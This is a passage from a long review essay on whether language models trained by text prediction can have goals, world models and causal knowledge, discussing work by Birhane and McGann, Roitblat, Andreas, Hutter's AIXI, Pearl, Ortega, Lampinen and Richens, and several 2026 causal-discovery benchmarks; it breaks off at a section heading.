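In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) dispute two assumptions they see behind strong claims about language models: that a language is a complete thing, and that data can capture all of it. They work in the enactive tradition of cognitive science, which starts from what living beings do to sustain themselves. They compare language to a river, since a sample of its water, however large, is not the river.

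They point out that much of what gives words their meaning is not written down. If someone says "Great idea" in a sarcastic tone, the tone may explain why the next speaker takes offence, but a bare transcript leaves it out. In Hoffmann's scaling law, an influence that left no trace in the text would belong to E, the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. This does limit what a model can learn from transcripts. The limit's practical importance depends on how often such influences matter and how often other text makes up for them, as when novelists describe tones of voice.

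Birhane and McGann also argue that a language model cannot take part in conversation as people do, because it lacks three things:

- **Embodiment.** People use words against a background of bodily needs and shared experience, and can fall back on that experience when words fail.
- **Participation.** Speakers work out what they mean together. In one study that the essay cites, requests for clarification came about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation.
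- **Precariousness.** A living being has to keep acting or it falls apart, and people also risk their standing whenever they talk to each other. A model has nothing at stake in what it writes.

Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use to get past automated moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People invent these words because they badly want to keep talking about something, and others understand them because they share the situation. Birhane and McGann accept that a model could swap words if prompted, but think it is unlikely to do so spontaneously to keep a conversation going.

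Some of their evidence is now old. To show that models lose track of a conversation, they use an exchange with ChatGPT from April 2023, which cannot support a claim about what such systems can do in principle. The point about stakes doesn't depend on any particular model, but it comes from a definition of agency under which only something precarious can be an agent. By that definition, a language model isn't an agent even if it completes every task people give it. This is a serious reason not to describe chatbots as if they were people, but it gives no reason to expect them to fail at any task except those that need a speaker who cares about the outcome.

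### The share of the work that people do

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) objects that current models carry "anthropogenic debt", meaning that they depend on people to do the hard parts of each problem.

1. General intelligence covers the full range of human problem-solving, including working out what the problem is and how to represent it.
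2. With current models, people do this part. What remains for the machine is to adjust its parameters.
3. A correct answer doesn't reveal how the system reached it, so a high score cannot show that the machine did more than this.
4. Therefore, the success of current models is partly human success and does not show general intelligence.

Roitblat lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the arrangement of the network, the training task, the choice of problems, the prompt and the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. He lists one machine contribution, adjusting the parameters. He compares giving a model full credit to congratulating a marathon runner who drove almost to the finish and walked the last few feet.

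One of Roitblat's examples comes from medicine. Goh and colleagues compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use the model. They described the model as working alone, but they had spent significant time developing its prompt, whereas the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the prompts. If he is right, some of the model's apparent skill at diagnosis came from the researchers' prompt.

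Roitblat also describes a puzzle in which someone cuts two red squares from opposite corners of a chequerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One could try every arrangement, or notice that each domino covers one red square and one black. The board now has 30 red squares and 32 black, so the dominoes cannot cover it. Noticing this requires a new way of looking at the problem, and Roitblat argues that no sequence of small improvements leads to it. He expected models to repeat such insights from published work but not to find new ones. That expectation has not held up. Patel reminded Sutton later the same year that models had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

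The second premise, on how the work is divided, is the most open to question. People decide how to split text into tokens, but training determines the numbers that represent each token inside the network, so "parameter adjustment" includes learning a representation. The 17 items also differ in kind. Developers choose the number of layers once, for every problem the model is used on. Evolution did much the same for the human brain, and people still get full credit for what they achieve. But people may have to supply a prompt, a choice of problem and a test of success again for each new task. Researchers could measure whether a model needs less of this help as tasks become vaguer, which would mean that people are doing a smaller share of the work.

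Roitblat is right that a score doesn't prove how a model got its answers. But the same is true of a person's exam score, so examiners set questions that memory alone won't answer. Roitblat himself asks for similar experiments.

### What changes after reinforcement learning

These arguments apply most directly to base models, which learn only by predicting text. Reinforcement learning removes only some of the objections.

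Sutton briefly discussed such models. When Patel said that a model with an Olympiad gold seemed to have the goal of solving mathematics problems, Sutton accepted that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. He called mathematics a special case because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas in the physical world, he said, "You have to learn the consequences." So his claim that there is no goal doesn't extend to these models, but his claim about where knowledge of the world comes from still does. Agents that learn by acting on a sandboxed computer, like those behind K2-Horizon, already learn some consequences from experience, though only the consequences of using software. Sutton also has a separate objection, that imitating people is the wrong place to start.

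Goddu and colleagues do not mention reinforcement learning (RL). This omission matters because they say animals gain instrumental knowledge by learning how outcomes depend on their actions, for example through operant conditioning, or learning from reward and punishment. RL trains a model on this kind of dependence. They could still deny that the model knows anything because it is a tool, but they could no longer say that it has only made predictions.

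*Shared worlds, shared minds* mentions fine-tuning from human feedback and treats learning by interaction as promising, so it disagrees with developers who use RL about how much interaction a system needs and what kind. The essay warns that trial and error has worked well in games and other settings with a clear measure of success but is hard to extend beyond them. Roitblat includes RL in his case by counting both the feedback and the rules for using it as human work. An automatic checker reduces the human feedback needed, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what the checker will reward.

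*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) addresses the question most directly. It grants that the training behind "reasoning models" gives them abilities structured by a purpose, but denies that this makes them genuine agents, because the loss and the rewards come from outside, the models do not sustain themselves, and they only react. Birhane and McGann's point about stakes supports the same conclusion, since a reward changes a model's weights without putting anything of the model's own at risk. Both objections allow that a model may reach the goal it was given, so better performance would not answer them.

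## The case that text prediction supplies the knowledge and other parts supply the goals

Some researchers agree with the critics that a system that only predicts isn't pursuing anything, but also agree with the advocates of scale that prediction teaches a great deal. They think a text predictor can supply an agent's knowledge, including knowledge of how people pursue goals, while some other part supplies the goal and the means of acting on it.

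### What text reveals about its writers

Andreas argues that predicting a text can require inferring its writer's beliefs and aims, and that these inferences then influence what the model writes.

Andreas demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, with no label for the kind of author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could then identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, but it can write like an author who does. When he set its starting state to the average for articles by authors who believe only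 A, it produced statements from A 89% of the time.

Andreas also surveys experiments on real language. In one, Li and colleagues gave pretrained models descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. When they edited a model's internal representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the model never then wrote an instruction to pour it out. Another experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the models already had some of the right answers, and the description of the writer affected whether they gave them.

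This is good evidence that describing someone's aim can steer a predictor, but weaker evidence that the predictor can achieve the aim, since a model that accurately imitates a bad planner will write bad plans. Andreas says the models of 2022 lacked several things an agent needs, including long-term memory and a way to solve planning problems. He proposes training on text as a starting point for learning by interaction, because raising an artificial agent from nothing, as caretakers raise a child, would take years.

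### How much of the world a text model needs

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can perform the tasks people set it across a wide range of subjects. It has worldly knowledge if it answers by using a world model, which for them means an internal model that preserves the causal structure of real things. (Goddu and colleagues object that "instrumental knowledge" normally means what animals learn from the results of their own actions.)

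Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. Someone picturing the objects would give the same answer to both versions. The result is too old to tell us much about current models, but it is still useful to test a model by rewording a question about the same situation and checking whether its answer changes.

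Like Sutskever, they think that compressing text may lead a model to represent what produced it, so instrumental knowledge could include some worldly knowledge. They call this a leap of faith, though one with some support. Researchers trained a small model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and could read the position of the pieces from its internal state. But this took more than a million training examples, and an Othello board has only 64 squares. The evidence from ordinary language was weaker. In one study, the similarities between colours inside a model correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive.

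Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model learns detailed knowledge of the world only where common training tasks require it, because representing and using such knowledge takes a lot of resources. This is a problem for the view that text prediction can supply the knowledge while other parts supply the goals. Pretraining teaches a model what helps it predict text, but an agent may need details that people seldom write down. They recommend building world models around an agent's goals, so that the models are detailed where the agent needs them to be.

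### When the results come back

In *Predictive Minds*, Jan Kulveit and two colleagues describe a language model as an unusual kind of active inference system. They count its outputs as actions because these end up in web pages, other software and plans that people carry out. The model mostly lacks a way to perceive the results. A web search can show it some of them during a conversation, but this doesn't change its weights.

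They foresaw three ways to close the loop, each tighter than the one before:

- A later model trains on web text that includes an earlier model's outputs.
- Developers fine-tune the next version on conversations with users.
- The model's weights change continuously in response to what users say.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that as the feedback loop tightens, models will become more like agents without anyone intending it, and will learn to change the world to fit their predictions. Feedback alone doesn't imply that models will learn to change the world. If a model's output appears on the web, its successor may learn to predict that output, but ordinary pretraining doesn't favour a model for having made later text easier to predict. Training would have to reward a model for the effects of its outputs.

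Active inference treats a preference, such as one for a certain body temperature, as a kind of prediction. According to *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024), an agent chooses its actions by assuming that it has reached its goal and inferring which actions most probably led there. The "Professor Smith" prompt works in a similar way, because it states that the answers are careful and the model then predicts what careful answers would be. The other option is to keep the goal out of the predictor.

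### An ideal predictor and a rule for choosing

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every possible computer program and keeps those whose output begins with the data seen so far. It gives each one a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes the prediction as a ratio:

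M(next symbol | data) = M(data followed by that symbol) / M(data)

Here M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and continues with a 1, and the other is 12 bits long and continues with a 0. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the prediction is 80% for 1 and 20% for 0. Solomonoff induction ends with this forecast and includes no rule for acting on it or for preferring either outcome.

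Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds a reward and a rule for choosing. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that acts, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. When only one action remains, his rule simplifies to:

chosen action = the a that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × r(q, a)

Here a is a possible action, and q is a program that could be producing the agent's surroundings. The sum covers every q that fits the agent's experience so far. ℓ(q) is the program's length, and r(q, a) is the reward the agent would get for action a if q were the true program. When more actions remain, AIXI adds up the future rewards it would get by also choosing the best action at each later step.

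For example, an agent might have to deliver a parcel by ferry or by road. Two programs fit what it has seen, again with lengths of 10 and 12 bits, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The ferry is running in the first program and cancelled in the second. Choosing the ferry earns 10 if it is running and 0 if it is cancelled, while the road earns 6 either way.

- Ferry: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Road: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6

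The agent takes the ferry. Now suppose that getting stranded costs 20. The ferry is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the agent takes the road, although its forecast for the ferry hasn't changed. (In AIXI proper, the agent isn't told these payoffs. The reward arrives as one more input, and the agent has to learn to predict it.)

The example shows that prediction can be separated from choice. Someone can give a predictor a new purpose by changing what counts as a reward, without teaching it anything more about ferries. This partly supports the critics, because even a perfect predictor makes no choices. But it also suggests that the part that makes choices could be small, since Hutter can write it in a few symbols.

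AIXI has to predict what would follow each action it might take, but a text model learns from records that mix other people's actions with the results. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) cites a finding by Wyeth and Hutter that forecasts extracted from a model of such records do not necessarily keep AIXI's guarantees.

### The cost of combining them

The theory doesn't show that real systems can combine prediction and choice with a practical amount of computation. No computer can run AIXI exactly. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) describes a version that can run and that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and size l, but its computing time grows as t × 2^l. If l is 100, that is about 10^30 times t. A more practical approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being given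 the rules, which is far from general competence.

A predictor's mistakes also matter more when a planner uses its predictions to choose actions. Suppose the delivery agent was trained on the records of couriers who never took the ferry in winter. Its loss on those records could be very low even if it wrongly predicts that the ferry runs in winter, because nothing in the records tests that prediction. A planner that searches for the best option will tend to find such mistakes, since an option whose value is overestimated may rank first.

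Suwandi puts a limit on the damage. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the learned model's estimate of a plan's value differs from the ideal predictor's by at most:

δ + √((ln 2) × c × η / 2)

η is the model's excess loss over the ideal predictor, in bits per training episode. c is a chosen limit on how many times more often the plan may enter a situation than the training data did, and δ is the probability that the plan leads to a situation beyond that limit. With η = 0.01 and c = 10, the square root is about 0.19. If the plan relies on a winter ferry that never appears in the data, δ can be close to 1, and the formula guarantees nothing however low the loss. Lower loss therefore helps an agent reliably only in situations that its training data covered well enough.

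Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *From AGI to ASI*. The Google DeepMind team, which includes Hutter, suggests that pretraining on internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of the ideal predictor, one that improves with scale. Following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning and decision-making. They say it is an open question how far current agent software does this, or models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) learn to do it internally.

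The predictor can also take over some of the planning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through possible plans. It still needs a reward to decide which action is best. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. It repairs the proof by making the agent sometimes act at random, so the guarantee now covers an agent that also tries things out, as the critics would expect.

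### A predictor inside a program

Most current agents combine prediction and action less formally, by placing a trained model inside an ordinary program called the scaffolding. The program runs the tools, stores the memory and determines when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between model and program after Descartes' division of mind from body.

When such an agent fixes a bug, for example, the model writes a command to run the tests. The program checks that the command is allowed, runs it, and returns the error message. This repeats until the tests pass or the program reaches its limit. Neither part has to calculate the expected reward of each option, as AIXI does. The model may simply write what someone fixing a bug would probably do next.

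One advantage of this design is that the model starts with the results of other people's trial and error. Written records contain working methods and corrected mistakes that an agent would otherwise have to discover for itself. The program can also leave exact calculation to reliable tools. Developers can log every action, block a tool or confine the agent to a sandbox without retraining the model.

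The main drawback of this design is that the model and the program around it can exchange information only as text or other symbols. For example, the program can account for the model's uncertainty about whether a file is safe to delete only if the model outputs that uncertainty in a form the program can use. In a brain, by contrast, prediction, choice of action and signals from the body influence one another continuously. A different prompt format or tool description can also change an agent's behaviour on the same task, so a model may seem less capable than it is until someone improves the software around it.

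A model trained on other people's records may also be bad at judging what will work with its own tools. One mistake can put it in a situation the records don't cover, where it is likely to make another. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot repair its errors, will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Feedback from tools helps only if the agent notices what went wrong and corrects it.

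The alternative is to build control into the learner, so that training also determines how it uses memory, when it looks for information and when it stops. MuZero and Dreamer, two game-playing systems, learn a predictive model to choose better actions. *The Cartesian Cut* suggests that such integrated agents could cope better with disturbances and depend less on hand-written rules. But they need varied experience of acting, which is expensive to collect, and they give people fewer places to inspect or block what the agent is doing. This trade-off is a prediction, since the paper offers no experiment comparing the two designs.

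When developers use RL to train a model on multi-step tool use, the model itself can learn which tool to choose and when to stop, even though the outer program remains in place. The idea that text supplies the knowledge and other parts supply the goals therefore fits an agent built around a base model better than it fits many newer agents.

### Whether a prompt can supply a goal

An agent usually receives the user's goal as a sentence in its prompt. Sutton's argument to Patel gives reasons to deny that this is a real goal. A prompt brings no reward and changes no weights, and a base model treats it as more text to continue. Goddu and colleagues would add that the goal belongs to the user, since they think language models perform only our tasks.

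AIXI uses its predictions to find the action with the highest expected reward, so more accurate predictions generally lead it to better actions. A base model given a goal in a prompt instead predicts what would follow such a prompt in human writing. More accurate prediction brings its output closer to what a person would have written, including the mistakes.

An agent arguably has a goal if it runs a test, reads the error and changes the code until the test passes, because the remaining error guides its actions. This meets the definition of purposeful behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave in 1943. Their definition covers a torpedo that didn't choose its target, so it doesn't require the agent to have chosen its goal. On this account, the goal belongs to the whole loop of model, program and tools, and the model might have no goal on its own.

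In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) attribute the goal to a character instead. Developing Andreas's idea, they argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They say it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, as it does for a character in a novel, even if it is doubtful whether the network has any goals. They leave open whether the network has some agency of its own. Anthropic, where the three work, describes the Assistant as "pure roleplay" before the later training and says the basic picture stays the same afterwards.

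A goal in a prompt can direct behaviour, but it doesn't belong to the model in the sense Goddu requires. It also doesn't lead to the lasting learning Sutton requires unless the outer program saves the lessons or developers train the model on them.

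## Whether a system that only observes can learn to intervene

A goal is of little use to an agent that can't tell what its actions will cause. Goddu and colleagues think prediction can never supply this knowledge, and they illustrate the point with their everyday traffic-light example. Researchers can test a more exact version of the objection, which comes from the theory of causation.

### Seeing and doing

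Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of this theory, distinguishes two probabilities. P(y | x), read as "y given x", is how often y happens when someone observes x. P(y | do(x)) is how often y happens when someone intervenes to set x. The two can differ if a third factor, called a confounder, influences both x and y.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half with a mild form of an illness and half with a severe form. Its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases, and the drug helps everyone a little:

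| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

P(recovery | drug) is 0.58, below the 0.72 for untreated patients, so the drug looks harmful. If the hospital gave it to everyone, half of those treated would be mild cases, and P(recovery | do(drug)) would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the hospital gave it to nobody, the recovery rate would be 0.60.

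A model trained on records that leave out severity would reach its lowest loss by predicting that a treated patient has a 58% chance of recovery. That forecast is right for the next patient in the records but wrong for a hospital deciding whether to treat everybody. Adding more patients to the records wouldn't help, because the bottom row of the table would look the same if the drug really were harmful. Someone who has records of severity, and knows that doctors used it to decide whom to treat, can work out the 0.70 without treating anyone.

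Observational data can sometimes answer questions about intervention, but only if it includes the right variables and we already know something about what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem, which holds that observational data is almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. For example, even unlimited observational data on only two variables generally can't show which one causes the other.

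### Taking one's own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes what can go wrong when a predictor starts to act. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and either box is equally likely to have the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trains on records of these games, which show the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

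As a predictor, the model is as good as it could be. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. Now let the model play by copying the expert. It opens box 1 or box 2 at random, so it wins half the time. But its history now contains "opened box 1", which in every record came before a prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty:

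P(prize | open box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion.

In a longer game the error can compound. Their second example is a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that copies the expert starts with no idea which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best to a third of what they were (0.25 against 0.75). But an expert pulls an arm six times as often when it is the best one, so a model that treats its own pull as an expert's multiplies the odds by 6 × ⅓ = 2. Its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%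 after a loss, whereas it would fall to about 8% if the model learned only from the result.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. Arm 1 was the best. In one run, the deluded copying model pulled arm 3 in all but one round and won five times. In another it mostly pulled arm 2, and in only one did it find arm 1. The model that learned only from results was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs. Six runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains the results.

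The same can happen in a conversation. If a chatbot that has never seen a restaurant's menu writes that cheeseburgers are on it, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues. The chatbot can then treat its own guess as evidence, because people who wrote such sentences in its training data had usually read the menu. This matters less when the context reveals more. If the menu is in the prompt, the model has the information those writers had, and its own words add no false evidence.

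Ortega and colleagues propose a solution in which the learner acts and an expert then says what it should have done. This requires an expert to be available. Records alone are not enough in general, even if they include every possible game. If the learner opens a different box from the one opened in a record, that record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the learner's choice may come from a game where the prize was in a different place.

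*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a second failure, which arises when a model predicts the actions of an agent that reaches some goal. Suppose a few experts save an hour by taking a mountain shortcut, but most walkers who try it get lost. A good predictor learns that taking the shortcut is a sign of a bad outcome, so it avoids the shortcut even if it could follow the experts' route to the end.

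Some partial remedies don't need a live expert. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict pairs of expert answers to the same problem. If being given one answer helps the model predict the other, the experts probably had information the model lacked. In one test, experts crossed a frozen lake and always avoided an unsafe patch, but the model was shown the patch only half the time. Under plain imitation, it would have crossed at random when the patch was hidden. When the paired predictions were used to correct for the missing information, it rejected the risky paths and took safe ones.

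### Learning how to experiment from records

Pearl argued in 2018 that a system which only fits observed data can't reason about actions, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that data a system receives passively can include interventions. For example, a scientific paper describes interventions and their results to readers who didn't carry them out.

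One argument is that a learner doesn't need to know the causes at work in a new system if it has learned how to find them. Suppose the training records show an expert working with many different systems. In each one, the expert changes every variable in turn, notes the effects, and uses the findings to reach a goal. The experimenting is easy to copy because it follows the same routine each time. Once the learner has followed the routine in a new system, it has the information that the expert would have had. It then has to predict what an expert would do with that information, which it can in principle also learn from records.

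The study used systems of five variables, A to E, with randomly drawn causal links and some noise. An agent had five steps to experiment, each time pushing one variable up or down and seeing what happened to all five. It was then told which variable to maximise. The agent was a small neural network trained only to predict an expert's recorded actions. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the agent had to maximise E. In the hardest version, the best move was to set D itself.

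The agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Simple rules can also do fairly well at this task, so Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four of them:

- repeat whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value
- repeat whichever experiment changed the goal variable most, reversing it if the change was downward
- set the variable that correlates most strongly with the goal variable
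- do the same after controlling for the other variables

The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. It had apparently learned to use the results of its experiments to work out a link it had never seen.

Changing every variable is impractical in a large system, so a second test used ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode. A cue marked the five, and the expert experimented only on those. The records left out some combinations of variables. When the agent met one of these combinations, it tested each relevant variable once, left the rest alone, and used the results to reach the goal.

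The last test used Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter base model that Hoffmann's team had built, without fine-tuning. In a game written out as text, the winning object was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, and the player had to find out which of these features counted. In each of three trials before the final choice, the player could change one feature of an object, choose that object and see whether it won. Chinchilla's prompt contained four worked examples of the game, in which only two of the three features counted. Chinchilla could solve new games in which the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

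This is direct evidence that next-word prediction can produce a model that can extend a strategy of experimenting. It is weaker evidence that the model would have come up with the strategy itself, since the prompt demonstrated it four times. Chinchilla also chose from lists of options, and the researchers had used other games to select the best of ten prompts.

These successes depended on two conditions that a critic could reasonably stress. First, the agent had to be able to act when tested. It did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced its experiments with a period of watching the system run undisturbed. Second, the records had to be varied. The main experiment used 1,277 different arrangements of causal links. With 428, the agent coped less well with new links, and with 195 it did poorly.

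Most importantly, the records came from an expert who experimented, which is why the results don't contradict Ortega's. The expert in the box game already knew the answer, so the records never showed anyone finding it. Lampinen's expert started without knowing the answer, picked the first variable to test at random, and based the final choice on results that were in the record. No hidden knowledge guided the actions, so the agent could copy them safely. Human writing contains both kinds of record. A programmer's account of finding a bug may include the failed attempts, while a recipe usually leaves them out.

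Text can also supply some of the information that recorded actions leave out. In another experiment, the winning object in the training records was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so nobody could tell from the games which feature mattered. Agents that had also trained to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape when the features were separated, and those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. However, somebody who knew which feature mattered had to write the explanations.

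### What a capable agent must have learned

If an agent could do well only by learning what causes what, its success would be good evidence that it had causal knowledge, however it was trained. Two theorems come close to showing that doing well does require this knowledge.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment of causally linked variables. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent has to decide well without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. They prove that if the agent's expected score stays within δ of the best possible after every such change, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model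 from its decisions. The model's errors shrink in proportion to δ when δ is small, and vanish when δ is zero.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The changes have to cover all the variables in the environment, including any the agent can't see. The agent's decision must not alter anything that affects its score, so the theorem covers diagnosing a patient but not treating one. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that act on their environment. The reconstruction can also fail in rare, finely balanced environments.

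A later theorem does cover acting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, where n is more than 1. They assume that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

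√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 if the agent can handle goals of 10 steps, and about 0.07 if it can handle 100. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't pursue together. It probably chooses the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices can be used to estimate the probabilities. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities.

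This theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state. The agent must learn what its actions lead to, but not which of two simultaneous events caused the other, so it needs less than a full causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Their proof shows that the agent's policy contains information about the effects of its actions, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

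Neither theorem requires an agent to act in order to learn. In the experiment accompanying the 2025 theorem, the agent trained on recorded journeys through an environment with 20 states and five actions. The recorded actions were chosen at random, so they reflected no hidden knowledge of the kind that misled Ortega's copyist. The model the researchers recovered from the agent became more accurate as the agent mastered longer goals, even though the agent still failed completely at some goals.

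The theorems also partly support the critics. Richens and Everitt warn that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the training data doesn't determine which one is correct. If the training text fits several causal accounts of a system equally well, a language model trained on it can't be relied on to act well in that system, however large it is, unless it can gather more evidence.

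### How well current models experiment

Several benchmarks published in 2026 put language models in simulated systems with hidden causes and let them run experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the variables meaningless names so that a model can't rely on remembered facts. The model must find the direct causes of one outcome within a budget for observations and experiments.

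Claude Sonnet 4.6 was good at identifying causes when somebody else had designed the experiments. It named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the results came from changing one variable while holding the others fixed, but in only nine when the other variables could change in response. When it had to design its own experiments, it seldom held the other variables fixed. A budget 125 times larger raised its score from 17% to 78%, mainly because it tested more variables. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to, and solved all 15 systems in a fixed set.

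Of the errors Liu and colleagues could attribute in systems with linear effects, they trace 94.4% to the design of experiments. Most of these errors come from Sonnet 4.6, though, and the count ignores what the models could have learned from observations they had already collected. When the researchers ran the missing statistical analysis themselves and counted its results as if the models had produced them, the share fell from 94% to 31%. In most of the remaining cases, the model had enough evidence but drew no answer from it. These systems have no hidden causes, so they resemble the hospital that records severity, and a short statistical script that uses only observations solves almost all of them.

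*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. A system such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor is producing less than it should, some of the causes are hidden, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a repair among about 25 controls. To pass, it must recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and correctly explain the problem. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

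Astra found a working repair in 53% of cases, more often than it could explain one. A script that ranks the controls by their correlation with output and then tests them found one in 51%. But Astra wasn't simply following correlations, because it still found a repair 56% of the time in systems where the correlation pointed the wrong way, as in the bottom row of the hospital table. There were only six such systems. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes.

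Agents in this test saw only their latest result and their own notes, which made it harder for reasons that have little to do with causation. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. Many models were also weak at deciding what to test. They did far better when the question told them which comparison to make, and nine of 17 then scored at least 96% under some agent design.

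A model can also predict well with poor causal knowledge. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 could predict a measurement on a new object after studying systems of six variables. From observations alone, its predictions were right 92% of the time, but it scored only 0.47 out of 1 for identifying the causal links. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80%, but its score for the links rose to 0.80. When a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, received records of well-chosen interventions instead of running its own, its accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48% to 90%, but it identified the links less well. This gives some support to the view that a learner gains something by choosing its own experiments.

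In Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, a classical algorithm identified causal links better than two language models. The algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below random guessing. The researchers present these results as a check on the benchmark's calibration, because its dense networks of links make guessing unusually successful.

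### What would settle it

The commercial models' results in these tests don't settle whether a model can learn to experiment from text alone. These models had further training after pretraining, which could explain their successes. Simple changes to the memory or the instructions improved several of them, so their failures may not be due to the limits of learning from text.

A better test would start with base models trained on ordinary text without agent records. Researchers would put them in new systems with invented variable names and some hidden confounders, and compare models that could run experiments with identical ones that could only observe. The prompt would state the goal but not show how to experiment. Researchers would also vary how many accounts of experiments the training text contained, much as Lampinen and colleagues varied the number of causal arrangements.

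Goddu's claim that no amount of prediction can teach a system to make things happen would be very hard to defend if the models experimented well in unfamiliar systems, and better the more such accounts they had read. If they still experimented poorly as they grew, while copies given practice at acting improved quickly on systems new to both, the critics would have good evidence that practice teaches something the text did not.

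## Whether language models can foresee what their actions will cause, and whether that helps them act

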